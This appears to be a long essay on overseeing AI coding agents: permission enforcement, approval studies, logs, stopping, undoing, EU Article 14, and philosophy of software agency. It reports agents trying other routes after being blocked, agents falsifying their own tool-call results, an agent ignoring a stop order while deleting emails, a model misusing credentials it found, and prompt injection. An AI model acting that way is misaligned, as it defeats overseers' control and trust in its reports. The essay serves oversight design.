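The argument for enforcement begins with the fact that a model's choices are unreliable. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control. Anthropic also warns there that an agent may do things on outside websites that the user didn't request, and may try another route after being blocked. Training and prompts, Anthropic says, "shape only what the agent tends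 to do". If a credential never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, even if the user is careless, the model is inventive or an attacker is involved.

Siren's temptations come from the task, not from an attacker. A model that resists an urgent deadline may still fail when a stranger's text misleads it about what the user wants, so a low score on Siren doesn't justify relaxing the network limits.

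In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the OpenAI breach was mainly a failure of containment and that security practices some thirty years old still decide the outcome. Since its own incidents, Anthropic has required its cybersecurity tests to run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access except to the model itself, and it wants someone to verify this before every test.

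Anthropic has also argued that the faults behind those incidents were narrow and unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Siren weakens that argument, because Mythos 5 misused what it found in a quarter of the scenarios even though its tasks were routine maintenance. However, the researchers had designed each scenario to tempt the model.

It is better to set permissions as if the agent had no restraint, and to train and test for restraint anyway. Engineers can check enforcement in advance on the routes they know about, but restraint is the only protection on a route they have missed. The developer with a bug to fix should therefore state the limits in the agent's instructions, but she shouldn't leave a production password within its reach, even if the model scored well on a test of restraint.

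Companies that run many agents internally also need someone to check that the enforcement works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes using external evaluators who work inside AI companies. They could examine whether each agent's permissions match its task, whether it can obtain credentials or data beyond what the task requires, and how long a successful escape goes unnoticed.

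## How people approve, watch, stop and undo an agent's work

The person who gives an agent a task can approve or refuse an action beforehand, watch the agent work, stop it, or undo the result. Laws and company policies often call all of this human oversight, but the four powers depend on different things, and a person can have one without the others.

| Power | What it needs | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
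| Approving beforehand | A prompt that makes the effect of the action clear, and a person who reads it and knows what the task requires | Catch harm in an action that triggers no prompt |
| Watching | A record the agent can't alter, and somebody who understands it in time | Prevent a single fast action |
| Stopping | A switch outside the model that also reaches whatever the agent has started | Reverse what has already happened |
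| Undoing | A saved earlier state, the right to restore it, and no outsider who has already used the change | Recall information that has left |

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic made auto mode, which checks actions automatically, the default in Claude Code. Its main evidence about human approval at the time came from a study of 1,053 professional testers. A research company hired them to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text was changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

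The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had blocked only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding a human check would have helped very little.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh. Some may not have read the command, and others may have read it without recognising the danger.

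The study has several weaknesses. The testers were reviewing code that wasn't their own and had nothing to lose, so they probably read less carefully than developers whose own work is at risk. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it in the article announcing the new default. It doesn't say how it chose the commands, which may have been the kind its classifier catches best. It also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

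These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers working on their own systems, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

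### Prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands that users are right to approve, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. More revealingly, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject prompts.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do before it starts, so the developer can compare it with what she asked for. When she is asked to approve a single command, she has to predict its technical effect, which the text of the command may not reveal, as in the Makefile example. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they catch. The agent can depart from an approved plan unless the harness or the sandbox enforces it.

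Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they surveyed. They argue that people have to stay involved because a request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and no model can supply information she never gave. This is a good reason to ask her about goals and exceptions, but a much weaker reason to ask about every command.

### What people look at when they decide

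For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Many focused on one part of the request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

Participants paid more attention when a request seemed riskier. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Most were more comfortable when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82%) or had clearly bounded access (81%), and 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data.

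These are sensible things to check, but nearly everyone (98%) was also more willing to grant read-only access. Although reading a file changes nothing on the machine, an agent can leak what it reads, and almost any task can justify a request to read a file. A developer who is less careful with read requests may approve access to a settings file that contains a password.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for a careless approval, because a command that copies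 a password leaves no trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

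Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers recruited through channels such as LinkedIn. Nearly half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, but the testers' results suggest that such answers overstate how careful people are.

### Rules that people write in advance

People who judge an agent's actions poorly in the middle of a task might do better if they set permission rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions related to an airport trip. The task required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

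One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the 10 actions that a model had selected for review, including all those that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model passed on some actions (44) | Wrote their own rules (35) |
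|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules therefore let the most overreach through. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the second's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

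The rules rarely let overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The study doesn't establish why. People may feel safer once they have written rules, but the two groups also saw different prompts, since "never" rules removed some of them.

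Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. Among the 94 valid participants from the random phase, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the late recruits didn't cause it. But only 16 people in that phase wrote rules.

It is debatable how much of this counts as failure. Somebody who agrees to $12 of travel insurance has arguably extended the task, and all 31 rule-writers who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so. Excluding that call, rule-writers still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% in the first group. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the simulation, they had said an assistant should never take.

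A rule protects people only if it decides in advance whether an action is allowed. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions the task required. For private information, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking any required actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they chose, and four broad categories may be too few. A narrower rule, such as permission to message one named colleague, is easier to commit to. The simulation had no real consequences, so it can't establish what people would approve with their own money.

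### Attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that each prompt from a harness uses up some of a person's limited attention, so prompts about harmless commands leave less for dangerous ones.

Suppose the harness sends n prompts. Let D(n) be the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt, and r(n) the chance that the person refuses such an action when asked. The share of dangerous actions she stops is

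D(n) × r(n).

Asking for approval more often covers more of an agent's dangerous actions, but it reduces the share of them that the user refuses. To take invented numbers, 10 prompts a day might cover 80% of the dangerous actions, and the user might refuse 60% of those, which stops 48% of the total. If the software running the agent asks about every action, the prompts cover 100% of the dangerous ones, but the user may refuse only 30%, which stops fewer than before.

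Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of prompts and then gets worse with each one. In the safest setting, the reviewer was always asked about fewer actions than the maximum. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from his assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not that they start out reliable. If people miss most dangerous commands even when fresh, fewer prompts will help only if each one is also easier to judge.

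An attacker can exploit the same limit by having an agent make many harmless requests before a harmful one. A person who has just approved sixty test runs can easily miss that the sixty-first command uploads a file.

The harness can save users' attention by showing approval prompts only for actions that reach outside the sandbox or can't be undone, and by describing each action's effect, such as "delete 40 files that have no backup".

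### Watching the agent work

Many developers prefer watching to approving. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. Watching seems to work best for errors that develop over several minutes, such as redesigning the wrong module, because a person has time to notice them. A deletion is finished before she has read the command.

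People rarely watch a long session from start to finish, so they also rely on *logs*, records of what happened and when. The harness can log each tool call and its result, the operating system can log which files and programs a command used, and an outside service can log the requests it received. An investigator usually needs more than one of these logs. For example, the harness's log may show that the agent ran the tests, but not that the tests deleted rows from a database.

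The agent must not be able to alter the log. METR found agents at OpenAI falsifying the results of their own tool calls. The explanations an agent writes as it works are long and a weak substitute for the log. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped them or read less of them because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, although 58% of Salerno's respondents wanted lasting records. An unread log won't prevent an accident, but it can still help afterwards.

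An *alert* is a message that software sends to somebody as soon as an event matches a rule, such as "a connection to an unknown host". Alerts take up the same limited attention as prompts. The person who receives one has to recognise how serious it is, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face breach, and has to have the power to act. An organisation can reduce the risk of a missed warning by deciding in advance which alerts pause the agent automatically, so that a person has to justify restarting it rather than stopping it.

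### Stopping

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her order was just more text for the model to interpret. A reliable stop has to work outside the model, by having the harness refuse further tool calls or the operating system end the process.

Even that may not be enough, because the agent's work can continue in several places:

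- Ending the agent's loop prevents new tool calls, but a command that is already running may carry on.
- Ending every process the agent started stops the work on that machine, but not a job on a build server or a subagent in the cloud.
- Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks new requests to other services, but not the requests they have already accepted.

Stopping an agent does not recall an email it has already sent. The agent's mail program hands a copy to a server, which passes it to the recipient's server. Ending the agent's process has no effect on that copy, because it is on a machine that belongs to somebody else. Stopping therefore limits harm that builds up over many actions, such as the deletion of a thousand messages one by one, but not harm that is complete after one action.

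Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. If it is stopped halfway through moving customer records to a new table, some records may be in both tables or in neither. Databases prevent this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Most sequences of tool calls have no such protection, so the system's designers have to decide at which points the agent can safely stop.

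Refusing a request may not stop the agent. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued its work another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new way respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are ruling out one action ("don't read my password file") or a whole approach ("don't attempt anything that needs my password").

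### Undoing

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before a change. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Three common techniques help with the first condition:

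- A *snapshot* is a copy of files, a database or a whole virtual machine at one moment. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agents, takes one before every destructive action.
- *Version control*, such as Git, keeps each version that somebody has committed. It doesn't cover files outside the repository or changes that nobody has committed yet.
- A *staged change* waits in a separate place until a person accepts it. A branch awaiting review is one example, and an email saved as a draft is another.

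Staging is often the best of these. The person decides after the agent has done the work but before it affects anyone, so she can judge the actual result instead of predicting it from a command. She can also reject the work without having to restore anything.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase changes that other people made after it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the snapshot, which removed both edits. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit preserved the second writer's change, but a person had to decide what to keep when both had changed the same line.

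Trying to undo the agent's work with other tools also removed work that people had added later. When a colleague had committed after the agent, a standard Git command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting the table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. These were small tests on invented data, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

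Applied to the bug-fix task, the three conditions give the following result.

| Step | Can the developer undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report and the code | There is no change to restore, but nobody can make the model's provider unreceive the text | Any password in the files, which she should replace |
| Install packages | Mostly, by removing them or discarding the container | Whatever an installation script did while it ran, including any data it sent |
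| Run the tests | In her own files, yes; in a shared database, only from a snapshot | Gaps where restoring the snapshot erased colleagues' later work |
| Edit the code | Yes, by returning to the last commit | The loss of any work of her own that she hadn't committed |
| Push the branch | She can delete the branch | Copies that colleagues have downloaded, and jobs that build servers have already run |

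Developers tend to review edits most carefully, although edits are the easiest step to reverse. They worry least about what the agent reads, but reading can't be reversed once the data has left. If the developer can give only one or two approvals her full attention, she should focus on what the agent may read and on the push.

When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, a second action, such as cancelling an order or sending a correction, may make up for the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies an old database method in which each step of a long task is paired with one that compensates for it. Actions without a compensating step need explicit authorization. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds that an "undo" button should make clear which effects it can't reverse, since people may take more risks if they believe everything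 is recoverable.

Researchers have given little attention to undoing an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found some means of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to undo an effect on the outside world.

Restoring the agent itself to an earlier state can also make it repeat actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always return an agent's conversation to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. If the harness removes the last ten steps from the conversation and one of them sent an email, the agent has no record of it and may send it again. The harness can prevent this by keeping a separate list of completed outside actions that it doesn't roll back.

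A harness can ask for approval only before irreversible actions, but this may not reduce how often it asks. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and rated 115 of them irreversible, but a reviewer working with AI suggestions gave the same class for only 75 of the 148 tools he rated. They also tested a version of their rules on recordings of earlier agent runs. The rules would have paused all 29 harmful actions they could trace, while a simpler rule that asked about every write would have paused 18. On harmless runs, however, the reversibility rules would have produced 1,904 prompts, nine more than the simpler rule.

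### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to INNOQ's online copy of the text, *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to deal with anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the stop should leave the system in a safe state.

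These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the trade association Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026.

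An agent that fixes bugs in an ordinary product isn't on that list, while one that screens job applicants probably is. The studies of approval therefore mostly concern agents that Article 14 doesn't cover, but the people who oversee high-risk systems have the same limited attention.

The article covers all four powers, and its warning about automation bias fits the evidence well. But asking people to stay aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Developers who knew of problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, and awareness would hardly help someone answering her fiftieth prompt. The word "effectively" is more useful to a regulator. A company could place fake dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many its overseers refuse. If they refused only one in seven, the oversight could hardly be called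 effective, even if every prompt had a "deny" button and every overseer had completed a course on bias.

The right to reverse an output suits a system that advises a person, such as one that scores loan applications for a bank employee, who can accept or disregard the score. But an agent's output may already be an action. If an agent screens job applicants and sends the rejections itself, a recruiter can stop it and send corrections, but she can't take back letters that applicants have already read. If the agent saves the letters as drafts, she can check them against the applications and delete any mistakes before anyone receives them.

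## Whether software without a body can act

When an AI agent sends a job applicant a rejection letter, people naturally say that it did something, but philosophers disagree about whether software can literally do things. They use *action* to mean something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens. Most theories of action start from people, who act by moving their bodies, and a language model has no body.

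### Basic actions

Arthur Danto pointed out in 1965 that people do many things by doing something else, as when someone moves a stone by pushing it. Such a chain of actions has to start with something the person does directly, which Danto called a *basic action*.

Donald Davidson argued in 1971 that these first links are movements of the body, and that there are no other actions. George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* quotes Davidson's conclusion: "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature."

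If a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, Danto would count two actions, the movement of her hand and the killing. Davidson counted one, because she has nothing left to do once she has moved her hand, and "killing the king" only describes that movement by its effect. Fink defends Davidson in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?* against Danto and Joel Feinberg, who held that only basic actions are bodily movements.

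Davidson argued that an event is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description, which explains how people can do things they never intended. A naval officer who presses a button to fire at one ship, mistaking it for another, has sunk the ship he hit by his own action. If a wave throws him against the button, the ship still sinks, but he hasn't acted.

Similarly, suppose an agent runs tests that delete rows from a shared database. If running the tests was the agent's action, so was the deletion, whether or not deleting anything was its goal. But if the network software resends an order after a timeout, with no new output from the model, the second order is more like the officer's fall.

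### A command that the harness refuses

The basic action of a software agent could be the text it emits, the tool call or the resulting change in the world. The case of a refused command helps us decide which. Suppose the agent in the bug-fix task requests a push to the main branch, and a deny rule blocks it. Did the agent do anything?

If an agent's basic action were the change in the repository, an agent whose command was refused would have done nothing, because nothing changed. That is hard to accept, since Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row, which would be odd if the agent had done nothing each time. Davidson also held that we only move our bodies and the rest is up to nature. The change in the repository is part of that rest, and here it depends on the harness, the network and the repository host.

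A model has still made a tool call if the harness rejects it, since the harness can't reject a call it hasn't received. But the harness also determines whether a piece of text counts as a tool call. In a chat without tools, the same text would only be an example of a command. "Making a tool call" therefore describes the text by its role in a system of rules, just as "making a bid" describes a raised arm at an auction.

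Emitting the text is the best candidate for software's equivalent of a bodily movement, because it doesn't depend on what the harness does next. The comparison is less of a stretch than it may seem, since Davidson wanted "bodily movement" to cover standing still and even mental acts such as deciding and computing, though he left those difficult cases aside.

In *Action and Trying*, McGinn sets out a view that gives the body no special place. He asks whether a person's body includes hair, clothing, tools or machines, and finds no clear boundary. On this view, all that people basically do is will things, and the world, including their own limbs, may or may not change as they will. A model whose command is refused would then resemble a paralysed person trying to raise an arm, but only if the model has a will.

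The same event can thus be both the emission of text and a tool call, and the change in the repository is a consequence of that event. If the harness refuses the call, the repository doesn't change, but the agent has still attempted to change it. This is a good reason to log refused calls as well as completed ones, because a company that records only completed calls loses the evidence of what else its agents tried to do.

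None of this proves that the model is acting when it emits text. By Davidson's criterion, it is acting only if emitting the text is intentional under some description. *Agents and their Actions*, an article in the journal *Philosophy*, describes a view on which genuine agency always involves intention, so an inanimate thing can be only an "ersatz" agent. Anyone who holds that view will deny that the model acts, whatever the harness does with its text.

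### Guidance

In 1978, Harry Frankfurt proposed that a movement counts as an action when the agent guides it as it happens, rather than when it has the right prior cause. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance if he is ready and able to intervene. A spider guides its legs as it walks, but if a boy tied strings to the legs and moved them in the same pattern, the spider would not be acting.

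An agent could delete a thousand emails in two ways, which differ in how much it can guide the deletion. It can delete them one at a time and read each result, so it can notice a mistake after each one. Or it can delete them all with one command and see the result only when they are gone. In the second case, like a person throwing a dart, the agent can take care beforehand but cannot correct anything once it has acted.

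A loop gives an agent these chances, but the agent may not use them. In the inbox case that Yan describes, the agent kept deleting after it received an order to stop.

A thermostat makes corrections but doesn't act, so correction alone isn't enough for action. Frankfurt's example was the pupil of the eye, which widens in the dark. The movement has a purpose and is guided, but by a mechanism in the person rather than by the person. For a software agent, this raises the question of what counts as the whole agent, since the model selects the next step, the harness controls what the model receives, and neither could fix a bug alone.

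An agent that follows a stranger's instruction because of prompt injection still directs its own behaviour. It reads results and adjusts its steps, but now towards the stranger's goal. It is more like a deceived person than like the spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. A harness that silently rewrote the agent's tool calls before running them would be closer to the boy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least four levels of action, from lowest to highest: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed movement such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-aware people. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and repairs its own edit can reasonably be placed at the spider's level. Whether it also acts intentionally depends on whether a language model can have intentions.

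### The case for a self-maintaining agent

Philosophers who work on embodied theories of mind would question whether software has even a spider's level of agency, because a spider has something at stake. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent.

*Individuality* means that the system makes and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell does this by building its own membrane, but a clock is one object only because people find it useful to treat it as one.

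*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its activity. Energy use doesn't settle this, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Nor do statistics about what influences what, since a person diving into the sea and a person falling off the cliff follow nearly the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues instead describe the agent and its environment with three equations:

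dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q.

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, which applies only for a limited time, T, the agent's state changes some of those conditions, p. For example, the diver uses her muscles to end her contact with solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down.

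*Normativity* means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. For a bacterium, that standard is survival. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body but serve no goal, so they aren't actions.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to language models. The table combines their findings with some of the earlier cases.

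| Case | Individuality | Source of its activity | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tremor in Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model answering prompts | No | No | No |
| A language model with memory, plans and tools | No | Partly | No |

As the last row shows, an agent loop does make a difference. A plain chat model responds to a prompt, while a model in a loop also responds to text it produced earlier, so it partly determines what it does next. A coding agent that installs a tool or rewrites its own instruction file fits the third equation quite well, because it changes the conditions of its later steps.

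On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that people build and maintain a language model, which has no part in producing itself. They also find it unclear whether the system is the text, the network that transforms it or the hardware. On norms, they argue that a model's standards come from its developers' training objectives, and add that a model doesn't detect its errors unless somebody prompts it to check. Coding agents now routinely run tests and repair failures without a new prompt, which weakens that evidence but doesn't affect the argument about where the standards come from.

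Barandiaran and Almendros therefore distinguish an *operation*, which an observer defines by its result, from an *action*, which the agent defines for itself. "Task" covers both. In these terms, the developer and the software can perform the same task, but only the developer performs an action.

The best reply is that people also take most of their standards from others. A nurse who follows hospital rules is acting, even though she didn't write them. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this if the individual adopts the rules and success or failure affects her in some way. Training arguably meets both requirements. When OpenAI rewarded an agent for taking control of a machine to finish an exercise, the reward changed how the model behaved later.

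But the developer chose the reward, and the model's continued existence didn't depend on anything it did. After training, what the model does mostly stops affecting it. If an agent deletes the wrong database, for example, the model's internal settings don't change.

The three conditions don't require a biological body, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow for agents that aren't living organisms. The dispute is about self-maintenance, which no current coding agent achieves. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that not having it may be a safety feature, since a system that could create its own norms could also reject its users' norms.

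### Kinds of agency that need no living body

Functional accounts define an agent by what it does rather than by how it sustains itself. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define an agent as anything that continuously senses and affects an environment, which may be entirely digital. The agent needs *grounding*, which means that something outside its symbols gives them consistent meanings. For example, a file name must lead to the same file when the agent returns to it. The paper is mainly about intelligence, but its definition of an agent applies directly to whether software without a body can act.

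Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server, with files for memory, code for making tools and access to the internet. A cooperative person gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent looks for work it can sell, compares what each method earns and puts more effort into the best ones. Ma and Narayanan conclude that the agent doesn't need a body to do this.

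However, the example is weaker because the plan still requires a cooperative person with a body and a bank account. The agent comes up with all the ideas, but that person transfers the money, proves an identity online and gets past checks that block automated visitors.

Luciano Floridi's account is broader. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise it, an agent needs the ability to act and enough autonomy to do so without outside control. Language models qualify on this account, and Floridi describes them as having "agency without intelligence". Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung also defend kinds of agency that need no living body. Butlin focuses on systems trained by reinforcement learning, while Dung treats agency as several abilities that a system can have to different degrees.

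Barandiaran and Almendros object that Floridi's definition is too broad, because it risks treating every output as an action. They compare reaching for a bicycle with being pushed towards it by the wind. Only reaching comes with a sense of intention. The comparison shows that an action needs direction from the agent, but not that the agent has to feel that direction, and a functionalist would deny that it does. They also propose reversing Floridi's phrase, so that language models have intelligence, which they get from human writing, without agency.

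A profile like Dung's avoids a yes-or-no answer. A coding agent might rate high on planning and low on setting its own goals. But a profile doesn't identify when an output becomes an action, so people who need a yes-or-no answer still have to decide that themselves.

The functional account is more useful for setting permissions, because an agent with nothing at stake can still read a refusal, find another route and delete a database. The embodied account is useful for avoiding the assumption that a persistent agent must want something for itself, since its persistence may come entirely from a goal that somebody else gave it.

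### What having no body changes

Language models are physical in that they run on computers, but Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, calls them disembodied because they don't live in a shared, lasting world through a single body in a particular place. He was describing chat models and left out systems that use tools. Tools let an agent change a shared world without giving it a particular location in that world.

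What an AI agent can affect depends on its permissions and any gaps in their enforcement, whereas a person is limited by strength, distance and time. Adding one host to an allowlist can immediately let an agent reach a server on another continent. The effort an action takes also no longer indicates how important it is. A person would find it much harder to empty a warehouse than to throw away a note, but an agent can delete a company's records or a temporary file with a command of the same length.

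A developer can also run as many copies of an agent as she can pay for. The copies don't behave identically, but they share the same training and its faults. A second copy reviewing the first one's work may miss an error for the same reason the first one made it, so its approval is worth less than a colleague's.

Software can be copied, which makes it harder to specify which agent did something. "The agent" could mean the model, one session of it, or a series of sessions that share saved notes. Permission should normally go to one session, because permission for the model would cover every copy.

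Software can also stop without losing its place. Shanahan points out that an operator can suspend a chat model between two words for any length of time without affecting what it writes next. A cook can't pause like that, because the pan would boil over. An agent with tools is somewhere in between, since it can wait for an approval without getting tired or forgetting, but the people it works with may change their code in the meantime.

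Agents are also easier to study because researchers can restart them from a saved point. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, it returned the model to the same moment many times with different evidence, which nobody can do with a human employee.

Having a body limits how often people repeat an action. Someone who tries a thousand doors gets tired and bored, and risks getting hurt. An agent's thousandth request is no more unpleasant than its first, and its user or provider pays for the electricity. Ma and Narayanan assume in their thought experiment that computing and energy cost practically nothing. In practice, the harness has to restrain the agent with rules, such as a limit on spending or on the number of attempts.

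A system can warn that a resource is running low without being harmed when it runs out. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, note that a phone can send increasingly urgent warnings about its battery even though nothing is at stake for the phone, which works perfectly well when somebody charges it the next day. Similarly, a budget in the prompt may influence an agent even if the agent loses nothing by exceeding it.

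An agent also has to work out where it is from what software sends it, which is mostly text. A person unsure whether a fire alarm is a drill can look for smoke or walk outside. An agent can run more commands, but the results come through the same channel, and whoever controls its environment can fake them. This is partly why some models mistook real systems for an exercise.

Text can give an agent good evidence about its surroundings, as AISI found when its sandboxed agent identified the Institute by name. But a convincing simulation would contain the same evidence. Grounding doesn't let the agent tell the two apart, because file names and tools can have consistent meanings inside a simulation. A limit on what an agent may attack should therefore work whether or not the agent believes the target is real.

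### Permissions compared with a body

If permissions determine what an agent can act on, they might be the nearest thing it has to a body. Barandiaran and Almendros write that tools define the "bodies" of agents built on language models. Beaulieu and Kriegman similarly argue that robots differ from other programs only in what they are "licensed to observe and alter".

The comparison with a body works quite well for a coding agent. Permission to read files is like a sense, permission to change them is like a hand, and the sandbox is like a skin. But a person can usually feel what she is touching, while a token may let an agent write to a database that it can't read. Such an agent can't guide its work in Frankfurt's sense, because it never sees the result. A designer who lets an agent change something should therefore consider whether the agent also needs to read it.

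Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, offer a stricter test. They say an artificial body needs a continuing state of its own, limits on what it can do, and actions whose consequences change what the same system can do next. A simulated body can meet this test, but they deny embodiment to persistent personal assistants such as Hermes Agent, because saved notes affect later answers without limiting what the assistants can perceive or do.

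A coding agent in a container comes closer than Hermes Agent does. If it breaks the package manager, it can't install anything for the rest of the session unless somebody restores a snapshot. Chen and Chen observed a similar effect in an artificial agent they built. The agent has a body that wears out, and it learns to talk a partner into protecting it. When they reset the body after each encounter, the agent's words still influenced the partner but no longer affected its own survival.

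Chen and Chen identify six earlier systems in which artificial agents use language and can run out of health or energy. These agents have more at stake than a coding assistant does. However, their designers decided what counts as health and what happens when it reaches zero, so Barandiaran and colleagues could still object that the norm comes from outside the agents.

The comparison with a body fails in other ways. Any number of agents can use the same credential at once, as those at OpenAI did, but two people can't use the same arm. A permission rule stops an agent only where some program checks it, whereas a wall needs no such check to stop a person. An administrator can also withdraw a permission mid-task, which removes a capability without injuring the agent.

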